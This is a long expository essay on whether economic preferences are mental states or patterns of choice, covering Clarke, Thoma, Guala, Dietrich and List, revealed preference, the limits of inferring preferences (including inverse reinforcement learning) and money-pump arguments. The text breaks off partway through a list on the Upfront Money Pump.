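Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, agrees with the mentalists that everyday preferences are more than patterns of choice, but denies that economists' models have to be about those preferences. On his account, when an economist writes that Eve prefers lobster to steak and steak to salad, this is shorthand for saying that she would choose lobster from any menu that includes it, and steak from any menu with steak but no lobster. Clarke compares this to a map on which a blue line between London and Bristol stands for a motorway, without implying that motorways are blue lines. In the same way, an economist can use "preference" to stand for a pattern of choices without claiming that preferences are nothing more.

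His case for this reading has three premises:

- One of the central aims of economics is to describe how external circumstances, such as prices, incomes and taxes, make a difference to people's choices.
- A discipline may reasonably accept a model for one aim and reject it for another.
- To read preference statements as shorthand for choices is to accept them for the aim of describing choices, and for nothing else.

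Clarke illustrates this with Adam, a consumer whom an economist models as having fixed preferences and always acting on them. The model is wrong about Adam's mind. It misstates how he ranks a thousand loaves against 900 apples, his real preferences shift with his mood, and he sometimes compulsively buys kitchenware he has no use for, although he would much rather rent films. Yet the model may still get his monthly shopping about right, because he will never be rich enough to buy a thousand loaves, the fixed preferences are a fair average of the shifting ones, and the economist has credited him with a liking for kitchenware that happens to match his compulsion. The economist should therefore accept the model if she wants to know how a tax would alter Adam's shopping, but reject it if she wants to understand Adam.

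This weakens the first premise of the argument from explanation. If Adam buys fewer loaves after a price rise, the price rise explains the change and is distinct from his choice, so the economist has cited a cause without citing a state of mind. But the model's accuracy depends partly on errors that cancel. If Adam got treatment for his compulsion, his spending on kitchenware would collapse, and an economist who knew only the pattern of his choices would not know why. Clarke doesn't claim that his reading is required or always the best one. He also sets aside Hausman's argument that preferences need beliefs to produce action.

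In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) accepts the mentalists' aim of explaining people's choices by their reasons, but argues that mental preferences do not help achieve it.

Thoma's flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both were available each time. He can explain this well by saying that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and expected tea to make her less nervous. Modelling her choices is harder. He knows that she wasn't indifferent, so her choices will look inconsistent, as with Hausman's coffee and beer, unless he describes the options in much more detail, as something like "coffee on a day without a meeting, with time to spare and enough left for the flatmate". Economists' preferences therefore rank finely described outcomes, whereas his everyday explanation relied on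 her attitudes to simple things, the taste of coffee and staying calm.

Thoma argues that a preference between two finely described outcomes explains very little, even if it is a state of mind. She imagines an adult watching a child swap cards that show mythical creatures. The adult asks why the child took a particular card, and the child says "because I preferred it". This sounds like mockery, because the adult wanted to know whether the creature is useful in a later game, completes a set, or is just prettier.

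We can often work out such simple attitudes from a pattern of preferences. But Thoma argues that a pattern of choices serves just as well, so the mentalist gains nothing by appealing to a mental ranking. If a person acted on her ranking, her choices are as good a guide to her underlying attitudes as the ranking is. If she acted against it, the ranking does not explain what she did.

The behavioural interpretation can also explain a choice, in a modest sense, by fitting it into a larger pattern. The economist I. M. D. Little defended this in 1949 against the complaint that a map made entirely from someone's market behaviour can't explain that behaviour, replying that a map of England does explain the terrain of England. I find this only half convincing, because a map shows how the valleys lie in relation to one another but not how they formed.

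### Choosing without weighing

Thoma thinks mentalism has a drawback too. She describes someone who gets up tired, thinks only of delicious coffee, and makes some. Had there been a meeting that day, she would have made tea. Her choices are consistent, but she has never compared the finely described outcomes, so she does not seem to have the mental ranking the mentalist attributes to her. Her choice is still intentional, and she has a reason for it. A model of preferences applies to her on the behavioural interpretation, but it is hard to see how it could on the mentalist one.

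There is some support for this in psychology. In decision field theory, a model of decision-making, a person attends to one aspect of an option at a time, her attention shifts at random, and she decides once her running evaluation reaches a threshold. She may decide without having considered every aspect that could matter.

Thoma cites the game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Clarke lists among the defenders of the shorthand reading, to explain how people could choose consistently without consciously weighing their options. People who choose inconsistently are open to exploitation, so learning or evolution could produce consistent choosers. The mentalist may reply that the weighing is unconscious. Thoma doesn't dispute that, but she sees no gain in supposing that unconscious weighing produces a mental ranking, which then produces a choice, when it could produce the choice directly.

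Amartya Sen had instead used similar cases to argue against inferring preferences from choices, since the person choosing may never have compared the options. In 1973 he suggested to his audience that they had probably not picked their chairs by calculating the pros and cons of every vacant one. Thoma replies that we should want the theory to cover people choosing chairs.

In a footnote to his textbook chapter, Hausman says that Thoma gives too much weight to an idealisation. He also argues that choices are no more finely described than attitudes are. The flatmate sees only coffee on one day and tea on the next, and he will be surprised when she has a sore throat and drinks tea on a morning without a meeting. This seems right to me, and it means that on either interpretation the modeller has to guess which features matter. But it doesn't help us decide whether the tired coffee drinker, whose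 choices fit the model as well as anyone's, has a ranking in her mind for the mentalist to describe.

Thoma concedes that the modeller must describe the options as the chooser believes them to be, or a change in the chooser's beliefs will look like an inconsistency. This brings some facts about minds into the theory, but Thoma holds that these are only facts about beliefs, and that preferences can remain choices among options described in this way.

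### Whether psychological evidence can count against a model

In "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that some of their colleagues were mistaken in wanting to revise economic theory in the light of psychology and brain research. Dietrich and List find three claims in the paper: economists should test a theory only against evidence about choices; a theory's content consists entirely of its implications for choices, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory; and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

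If these claims are right, an economist who models Jill as maximising utility has said nothing about her mind, and a psychologist who finds no such process there has not contradicted the economist. The reasoning needs two premises:

- The content of an economic model is a hypothesis about choices.
- We can test a hypothesis only by checking the observations that it implies.

From these it follows that only observations of choices, and of the circumstances in which people make them, can support or undermine a model.

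Clarke accepts the premise about content and rejects the one about testing, for which he gives a counterexample. Researchers spend a year offering Conor different combinations of Coke and Pepsi, and find that he always takes the one with the higher value of

$$a \ln(\text{cans of Coke}) + (1 - a) \ln(\text{cans of Pepsi}),$$

with $a = 2/3$. The same formula fits 19 other people, each with a different $a$. Rose's is 1/4. Offered eight Cokes and two Pepsis or four of each, Conor takes the first and Rose the second. The chief economist at Coke uses the 20 values to estimate how $a$ varies among all American soft drink consumers, which is a hypothesis about choices and nothing else.

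Twenty people is a small sample, and a year-long experiment on a thousand would cost too much. But suppose the researchers notice that the electrical response of a person's skin while drinking a Coke predicts $a$ very well. They can then measure a thousand people's skin in place of their choices, and the results may show that the original estimate was wrong. So biological data can undermine a model that is only about choices. (The researchers did have to use choices to establish that skin response predicts $a$. Psychological evidence gets its bearing on the model through that link.)

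Clarke's reading still rules out some criticisms. If a psychologist objects that the formula is a bad model of desire because people rarely choose what they most strongly desire, the researchers can reply that they never offered it as a model of desire. The psychologist's finding would matter only if it gave the researchers a reason to expect different choices.

Dietrich and List reject both premises. They argue that the content of a theory often goes well beyond the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists see a trail of condensed vapour in a cloud chamber and conclude that an electron went through it. The usable evidence also grows as instruments and experiments improve, as it did with the microscope. Dietrich and List see no reason why economists should exclude what people say about their choices, or what happens in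 their bodies. They also object to requiring theories to assume maximisation, since whether people maximise anything is a question for research. Simon's account of people who settle for what is good enough is therefore a legitimate theory, though it may turn out to be false.

Two theses often go under the name of revealed preference. One is that economists should use only choices as evidence, and the other is that economic theories describe only choices. An economist can accept the first and still believe in mental preferences, because choices may be how we find out about them. Dietrich and List note that the word "revealed" suggests this view. Clarke takes the reverse position. His models are about choices only, but any kind of evidence may bear on them.

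Their positive argument for mentalism is this:

- Our best theories of economic decision-making contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
- In any normal science, we should provisionally treat what our best theories posit as real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
- Economics is a normal science.
- So we should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories.

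The argument is valid, but I doubt that it does much to support mentalism. The escape clause applies widely in economics because, as Hausman's chapter acknowledges, most of the axioms and additional assumptions of utility theory appear to be false. Dietrich and List can answer that every science simplifies, and that a physicist's model of a planet is still a model of a planet. But then the argument supports only the weaker claim that people have states that work roughly as rankings do in the models.

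A preference's role in a theory also does not establish its role in a person. In the model, Jill's ranking plays the role that desires play in everyday explanations. Dietrich and List take this as a sign of a mental state. Clarke and Thoma decline to infer that a single thing in Jill ranks all the options and moves her to act.

### Crabs, committees and the word "mental"

In *Preferences*, Guala rejects both interpretations. In one example, Tony and Vincent both dine at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes, rightly or wrongly, that it's closed. They make the same choice despite having different preferences, so preferences can't simply be choices. Guala concludes that preferences are dispositions to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs.

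A disposition is a property like being fragile or soluble. We can know that a vase is fragile without knowing what happens inside the glass when it breaks. Things may also share a disposition for different reasons. After getting food poisoning, Tony refuses pepperoni pizza three times. The first time he feels sick at the thought of it, the second time he remembers the illness and decides against it, and by the third he avoids it out of habit. His preference stays the same, although a different process produces each refusal.

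All three processes are psychological in Tony's case, but they are not in others. Guala shows this with two decision-makers whose preferences form the same cycle. One is a person comparing cars X, Y and Z for comfort, speed and price, and the other is a university committee of three ranking candidates X, Y and Z for a job.

| Car buyer | Committee | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
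| Comfort | First member | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Second member | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Third member | Y | Z | X |

The buyer finds it tiring to weigh all three attributes, so she compares the cars in pairs and picks whichever wins on two of the three. The committee has to vote on the candidates in pairs, as Jill's household did on its food. Both end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. We need psychology to understand the buyer's cycle, and we might end it by presenting the cars differently. We would have to change the university's rules to end the committee's cycle.

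Economists and biologists apply the theory of choice even more widely. Biologists have found that laboratory mice follow a regular demand curve when they have to work for different kinds of water. They have also found that hermit crabs given electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Guala's slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

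Dietrich and List could accept nearly all of this and still call the preferences mental, because they count a state's role as a sign that it is mental. By that standard, a committee's ranking could be mental too. Guala replies that if "mental" means so little, it is a mystery why economists have argued about it so fiercely. He says the quarrel is only partly about words, because behavioural economists want their colleagues to adopt the theories and methods of psychology, while the colleagues want to keep the theory of choice separate. Hausman accepts that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in Guala's sense but limits his own account to people, so his remaining disagreement with Guala on this point is mostly about vocabulary.

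Using psychology does not commit an economist to mentalism either. Guala's example is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and a loss weighs more heavily than an equal gain. Kahneman and Tversky used psychological findings to correct the shape of the utility function. An economist can use the improved function just as they used the old one, and interpret it as describing dispositions.

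### When the difference matters in practice

The most obvious practical disagreement is over what evidence to collect. An economist who follows Gul and Pesendorfer will ignore questionnaires and brain scans, while one who follows Clarke, Guala, or Dietrich and List may use them. Clarke disagrees with Gul and Pesendorfer about evidence even though they agree about what preferences are, since all three hold that economic models are about choices.

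Dietrich and List argue that mentalism matters when several explanations fit the same choices, and they take an example from Sen. A woman who would take the larger of any two apples at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one at a dinner party, and she takes the medium one. If the large apple has gone, she takes the small one. She chooses the medium apple over the small one only when the large one is there, which violates alpha, so no ranking of the apples fits her choices. Her preferences may depend on which other apples are offered, so that a medium apple beside a large one is a different option from a medium apple beside a small one. Or she may be following a rule of politeness, or want her host's approval.

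Dietrich and List think there is a fact about which explanation is right, and that economists should look for evidence to distinguish between them. Economists could ask the guest, or look for situations in which the explanations imply different choices. For instance, a guest who wants approval might take the large apple once the host has left the room, while one who follows a rule would not.

A defender of the behavioural interpretation can also use the empty-room test, because what the guest would do there is one of her possible choices. On Clarke's view, her answer to a question also counts as evidence of what she would choose elsewhere. The interpretations therefore lead to different research only if two explanations agree about every choice she could make. In that case, a mentalist will keep looking for the right explanation, while an economist interested only in choices can stop. Dietrich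 and List want models whose inner workings match the processes in the chooser, and they cite a growing body of such work, including their own on the reasons behind choices.

### Preferences that last only as long as the choice

Unlike all these writers, Murray Rothbard did not assume that a preference can outlast the choice that reveals it. He belonged to the Austrian school, whose economists follow Ludwig von Mises in deriving their theory from the idea of purposeful action. In 1956 he proposed the term "demonstrated preference" for what a choice shows someone to prefer at the moment of choosing. His main objection to revealed preference theory was that economists used it to uncover preferences that persist over time.

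Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026), in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, put this into formal logic. On their definition, a person $a$ demonstrates a preference for end $E$ over a different end $F$ at time $t$, written

$$E \rhd_a^t F,$$

if at $t$ she performs an action directed at $E$ while another action, directed at $F$, is available to her. If Robinson Crusoe builds a boat when he could have built a net, and he regards both as capital, he has demonstrated no preference, because the end is the same.

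Their theory also includes a ranking of ends for each person at each time. The ranking has no ties and must agree with the preferences she demonstrates at that time. No axiom connects her rankings at different times. So if Jill can have either fruit on both days, and takes the banana on Monday and the pineapple on Tuesday, she strictly preferred each on the day she took it, and the two choices don't conflict. The same is true of her purchases of (4, 2) and (2, 4).

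This position is hard to place between the two interpretations. The ranking is separate from the choices, as mentalists hold, but we know only what the choices demonstrate about it. The choices also involve more than observable behaviour, because Komendarczyk and colleagues distinguish actions by what the person means by them. Walking for exercise and walking to work are different actions, so an observer who saw only someone walking could not tell which preference the walker had demonstrated.

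Komendarczyk and colleagues encoded their axioms in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and used it to construct an imaginary Crusoe economy that satisfies all of them. This proves the axioms don't contradict one another, but it isn't evidence that people conform to them.

This disagreement affects an economist's work more than any other here. If preferences needn't last from one purchase to the next, a sequence of purchases that violates GARP is not evidence that the buyer is irrational, and there is no single utility function to recover. Komendarczyk and colleagues accept this, and hold that the basic propositions of economics follow from the logic of action and that statistics can illustrate but not refute them. But anyone using last year's sales to predict the effects of a bread tax must assume that tastes stay roughly the same from one shopping trip to the next.

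## What choices alone cannot settle

Even if a person's tastes stay the same and an economist can watch him for as long as she likes, she may be unable to tell what he wants. He may have false beliefs or be bad at getting what he wants, and in either case his choices will fit more than one ranking of his options. Economists and philosophers have found ways around most of these difficulties, but each one requires the economist to know or assume something about the person that his choices have not shown.

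### False beliefs

Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that preferences lead to choices only by way of beliefs. He uses the case of Shakespeare's Romeo, who poisons himself when he could have Juliet. Romeo thinks she is dead, so as far as he knows, his options are death or life without her. Someone who went by the choice alone would wrongly conclude that he prefers death to Juliet.

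We can repair the inference by listing the options Romeo thinks he has, as Thoma recommends. His choice then shows that he would rather die than live without Juliet, but not how he ranks a life with her. However, this requires knowing what he believes, and Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, points out that we can infer beliefs from behaviour only if we already know the person's preferences. Romeo's suicide is equally consistent with loving Juliet and thinking she is dead, and with knowing she is alive and preferring death to a life with her. His marriage to her a few days earlier counts against the second reading only if we assume that he knew whom he was marrying and hasn't changed his mind.

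Economists often get round this by assuming that people's beliefs are true. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices, describes the usual version, rational expectations. It assumes that people's beliefs about what will follow from their actions match the actual probabilities, which an economist can estimate from enough data. The assumption is reasonable for a commuter who has caught the same bus for years, but applied to Romeo, it again implies that he prefers death to Juliet.

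### What else is on the menu

In Sen's (1993) *Internal Consistency of Choice*, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the fruit basket but would have taken it if there had been another. Her choices violate alpha, which requires that an option chosen from a larger set also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Nobody at the table would think her inconsistent, though, because she is following a familiar rule against taking the last one. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

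Her two choices also fit a different explanation. She may see a second apple in the basket as a sign that there are more in the kitchen. Luce and Raiffa published an example of this type in 1957. In one version, a diner orders chicken when the menu lists only chicken and steak, but steak when it also lists frog's legs, because a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a steak. We could tell the two explanations apart by having the host mention that the two apples are the last in the house. A polite guest will still take one, since that leaves another, but a guest who was guessing at the household's supplies may leave both.

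*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) argues that preferences can depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. You might be delighted if your host at a garden party led you to the most comfortable chair, yet never take it yourself. An observer who recorded only the chairs you chose for yourself would not learn that you like that one best.

The usual remedy is to describe the options more fully, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" become different options.

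### How finely to describe the options

This remedy is too permissive because it works for everybody. John Broome illustrates this in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods* with a man called Maurice. Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering in the Alps because mountaineering frightens him. He chooses staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

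Maurice's choices form a cycle, which we can remove by splitting "staying at home" into two options, staying after turning down a trip to Rome and staying after turning down the mountains. He likes the first and is ashamed of the second, and his choices are no longer inconsistent.

We could do the same for someone who chose by rolling dice. If we describe every option as "this, when those were the alternatives", no option ever appears on two different menus, so no record of choices could fail the test. Treating each date's ice cream as a different good has the same effect.

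With these finer descriptions, Maurice's ranking must also compare staying at home after turning down Rome with staying at home after turning down the mountains. No one can offer him that choice, because each option already specifies what else was on offer. The drawback is that the finer descriptions make him consistent by attributing to him preferences he could never act on.

Broome allows us to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational to mind having been a coward, Maurice's two evenings at home are different outcomes, and he is consistent. If it isn't, they are the same outcome, and he is inconsistent. Under this rule, some choices count as inconsistent again, but an economist who wanted to assume only that preferences are consistent must also decide which preferences are rational before looking at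 the choices.

As Beck reports, Thoma asks that descriptions of options match what the chooser believes and include any feature the chooser perceives that would change the choice. The economist then has to judge only whether a feature makes a difference, not whether it is worth minding. However, if "what else I could have had" counts as a perceived feature, then every violation of alpha is a case where that feature made a difference, and Thoma's second condition would redescribe the options so that no violation remains. Hudík, in *When x Becomes x′*, notes that choice theorists have no systematic way to tell when an option stays the same from one menu to another, and rely on intuition and skill in modelling.

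### Odds and values

Bets raise the same difficulty in numerical form. Ruth is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry. It seems to follow that she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. But suppose she cycles to work on dry days and needs the bus fare on wet ones, so that a dollar is worth twice as much to her when it rains. If $p$ is her probability of rain, she is indifferent when

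$$p \times 2 = (1 - p) \times 1,$$

which makes $p$ equal to 1/3. Economists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which she receives it.

Offering Ruth more bets doesn't help. Take any ticket that pays $x$ dollars if it rains and $y$ if it is dry, and let $u$ be the value of money to her on a dry day. The two accounts of Ruth value the ticket as follows:

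| | Value of the ticket |
| --- | --- |
| Rain has probability 1/2, money is worth the same in all weathers | ½u(x) + ½u(y) |
| Rain has probability 1/3, money is worth twice as much in the rain | ⅓ × 2u(x) + ⅔u(y) = ⅔u(x) + ⅔u(y) |

The second value is always four thirds of the first, so both accounts rank the tickets in the same order, and Ruth would have to bet the same way whichever account was true.

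The standard solution comes from Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 how to derive probabilities and utilities together from choices among bets. His method assumes that a prize is worth the same to a person in every state of the world. Robert Aumann objected in a 1971 letter to Savage, with the example of a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. Money may mean little to him if she dies, so he might bet on her survival at poor odds, and Savage's method would overstate how likely he thinks she is to survive.

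The other solution is to find out one of the two quantities independently. If the weather records show rain on one day in three, and we assume that Ruth knows this, then a dollar must be worth twice as much to her in the rain. Rawat and Rust describe a study that instead infers the beliefs of professional tennis players from where they aim their serves. Its economists assumed that winning a game is worth 1 to the server and losing it 0, and restricted the form that the beliefs could take. The choice of serve then shows how likely the player thinks she is to win with each one. If a player was also saving her energy for the next set, the economists would mistake the effect on her serves for odd beliefs about serving.

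### One record, several procedures

People do not always choose what they think is best, and Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, argue that what we can infer from a choice depends on the procedure behind it. For example, an employer might receive job applications in alphabetical order and take the one on top without reading it. His choices would pass every test of consistency, so an observer who saw only those choices would wrongly conclude that he thinks Adams a better candidate than Baker.

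The remedy is to record more than the menu and the choice. If we note the order of the files and see what he does when someone shuffles them, his method soon becomes obvious. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, developed a theory for this type of data. It covers Simon's satisficer, who takes the first option that is good enough. An observer who ignored the order and recorded only which options she ever took from each set would find her choices consistent and conclude that she was indifferent among all the satisfactory options. With the order recorded, the observer can see that she always takes the first satisfactory one, but still can't tell whether she would have liked a later one better if she had kept looking.

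In their other example, a traveller choosing a hotel first rules out any hotel if another has more stars and costs less. She then picks her favourite from the rest. Suppose A has five stars and costs £150, B has four stars and costs £100, and C has three stars and costs £120. C, which is by the sea, is her favourite, followed by A and then B.

| Hotels available | She takes |
| --- | --- |
| A and B | A |
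| B and C | B |
| A and C | C |
| A, B and C | A |

She takes C when only A and C are available, and A when B is available as well, which violates alpha. If we assume that she always takes the best hotel available, no ranking fits these choices. If we know that she uses the two-stage procedure, they make sense, and we can infer that B eliminated C, because adding a hotel that she doesn't take can change her choice only by eliminating the one she would have taken. Rubinstein and Salant prove that a complete record fits some procedure of this kind exactly when it meets one condition: if adding an option makes the person switch from her previous choice to some third option, she never takes that previous choice when the added option is present.

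On the ordinary rule, her choice of B over C shows that she likes B at least as much as C, but on the two-stage rule, C could still be her favourite of all three. Rubinstein and Salant conclude that each procedure needs its own rule for inferring preferences from choices. The economist therefore has to pick a procedure before inferring any preferences.

Rubinstein and Salant give the extreme example of a person who has a clear idea of what makes him happy but, because of some fault in how his mind works, always chooses what makes him least happy. His choices are consistent, but the ranking we would infer from them is the exact reverse of his own.

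Köszegi and Rabin (2008) reach a similar conclusion for people who make no mistakes. They argue that even unlimited data on choices can never show which situations make people better off unless the economist adds assumptions or another kind of evidence, such as measures of happiness. Köszegi and Rabin (2007) had argued that, with suitable assumptions, choices can reveal both a person's preferences and how he fails to act on them. Critics doubt that people always have such underlying preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects that economists who correct people's choices for mistakes are imagining a rational agent inside each person, with stable preferences that psychology distorts before they are expressed in choices.

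### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Computer scientists face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine infers what people want by observing what they do. Most methods assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption.

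In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a person has a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a complete plan of behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. To make the machine's task as easy as possible, they assume it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The machine then has to split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner that together would produce it.

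Any reward function will do. Whatever the person does and whatever reward function we credit him with, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces exactly what he does. The proof takes one line. (Afriat's theorem avoids this because it takes the planner as given and asks only whether some utility function fits.)

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three splits that always work, whoever the person is:

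| | What the person values | How he plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest number |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest number |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Does what he does regardless of value |

A person's choices reveal their preferences only if we already assume something about how the two are related. If we assume that a man always chooses what he prefers, then when he locks himself out of his house, we have to conclude that he wanted to be locked out. But his choices are equally consistent with the assumption that he always does the opposite of what he prefers, in which case he wanted to avoid everything he has ever done.

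Scientists normally deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest, and one might expect this to dispose of all three. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that the rule favours the absurd ones:

- Any explanation must reproduce all the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour.
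- Each of the three splits adds only a line or two to such a description, so each is close to the shortest possible.
- A sensible explanation must also specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were, and this takes more information.
- So a rule that prefers short explanations will prefer the three splits to the sensible one.

The first two steps are proved for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character. The third step is a conjecture, for which Armstrong and Mindermann offer evidence. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to get such details right. People also disagree about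 which choices are irrational, and change their minds when someone argues with them.

A short theory of human error might one day overturn the third step, but another of their results means that simplicity still couldn't settle what a person wants. Suppose we reverse both halves of the sensible explanation, so that the person hates everything we thought he wanted and always aims for the outcome he likes least. The behaviour is the same, and the program is longer by little more than two minus signs, so preferring short explanations can't tell us which of the two is right.

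The practical danger is that a machine will confidently pursue the wrong goal. Every reward function fits the observed choices, so whatever the machine does, under at least one of those functions it falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the greatest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since observation alone can't produce these judgements, people must already share some assumptions. Rubinstein and Salant's economist chose a procedure before inferring a preference, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine also needs assumptions before it can infer one.

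### How much an added assumption recovers

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for the weakest assumptions that would let them infer preferences from choices. In one of their examples, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. With a method that allows only for random mistakes, we can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

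"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" first assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the anti-rational reading, in which she wants the opposite of what she pursues, fits every task equally well. The paper therefore adds one of two assumptions: either the person is close to optimal, or the machine already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. It tests both on simulated agents with various biases moving around a grid, using a neural network to learn each agent's planner. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network's inaccuracy outweighed this gain. Better networks would reduce that loss, but the machine would still need one of the two assumptions.

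In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate looked for the exact conditions under which a method for inferring preferences still gives acceptable answers when its assumptions about the planner are wrong.

Goals remain uncertain even if we grant that people plan perfectly. If we add to a driver's reward function a bonus for arriving at each junction and an equal penalty for leaving it, adjusted for how she discounts the future, the bonuses and penalties cancel along every route, so she drives exactly as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general result that behaviour identifies rewards only up to adjustments of this kind, however rich the data. Rawat and Rust explain that this matters when the environment changes. If a diversion means that turning left leads somewhere new, the bonuses she used to get for turning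 left no longer cancel, and the two reward functions predict different routes.

Two common remedies both assume that the planner is known. One is to fix the value of some action in every situation. Economists who studied people reading serialised fiction, for example, assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what happens after a change. The other remedy is to observe the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, which determines the rewards up to a constant. If the planner is not assumed, no number of environments can rule out any of Armstrong and Mindermann's three splits.

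Unrecorded constraints can also look like preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, notes that someone who seems to prefer staying at home may have children to look after or no way to travel. Choices may also reveal less when the person is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learners when all we know is that their average performance approaches the best possible. In general, we can recover which action they like best in each situation, but not how they rank the others. If we also assume that they choose better actions more often in a particular mathematical pattern, we can recover the ranking to within some error, but that pattern requires them to know the value of each action exactly.

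Collecting more of the same data doesn't help when two possibilities produce identical records. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) has a short proof. Suppose the preferred action differs between two possible worlds, but everything we could observe is the same in both. Any procedure then gives the same answers, with the same probabilities, in each world. Its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most one, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

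Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show how this can happen with a biased person, and when interfering can help. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, and learns from the results, but overlooks one success in five. An option that succeeds half the time will seem to him to succeed 40 per cent of the time. He will behave exactly like a person who notices every success and whose option really succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which of the two he is.

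A person with confirmation bias, by contrast, explains away failures of an option he already believes in. Biechy and colleagues suggest making the option fail many times in a row. A clear-sighted person will give up on it, while a biased person who is confident enough will keep choosing it. After enough failures, a single further choice distinguishes the two with as small a chance of error as we like. The test doesn't work on the man who overlooks successes, because he sees failures as clearly as anyone else. It also assumes that the observer knows which two types she is choosing between, and that both start with the same beliefs. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether anyone could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

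## Whether preferences must be consistent

Economists usually assume that preferences are consistent, whether they infer them from choices or specify them in advance. The best-known argument for this assumption is that people with inconsistent preferences will pay for things they could have had for nothing. Even if the argument works, real people may be inconsistent, and then economists must decide which of their conflicting preferences to treat as the real ones.

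### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 whose dean can give her any of three contracts:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gets a grander title for only $500 less in pay. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money to give up.

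She starts with A. The dean offers to swap it for C if she pays him $1, and she agrees because she prefers C. She then pays another $1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $3 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

She could try refusing to pay for anything. Gustafsson replies that if she prefers C to A, she must prefer it by some margin, so she would pay some small price. She could also be made to give up something other than money. Hausman's Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and uses acceleration only to break ties, would not give up any efficiency for a faster car. But between two equally efficient cars, she would still choose the faster one if it were a tenth of a second slower than advertised, so an exploiter could take some acceleration from her instead.

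A better defence is to look ahead. If the academic knows that all three offers are coming, she can reason backwards. Once she held B, she would pay to swap it for A, so accepting B at the second offer means ending up with A and having lost $3. She would rather stop at C, having lost only $1. The money pump then fails, because she has paid $1 for a contract she likes better than her first one and makes no further trades.

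Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, answered with a pump that foresight can't stop, because the exploiter persists when the victim refuses. But the victim has to predict her own later choices, including choices she would face only after making a mistake. Why should she trust herself to be rational then? Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this weakness. In the version that Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the academic again holds A, and the dean announces his offers in advance:

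1. She can pay $1 to keep A and hear no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B, free of charge.
3. If she refuses that too, she can swap A for C, free of charge.

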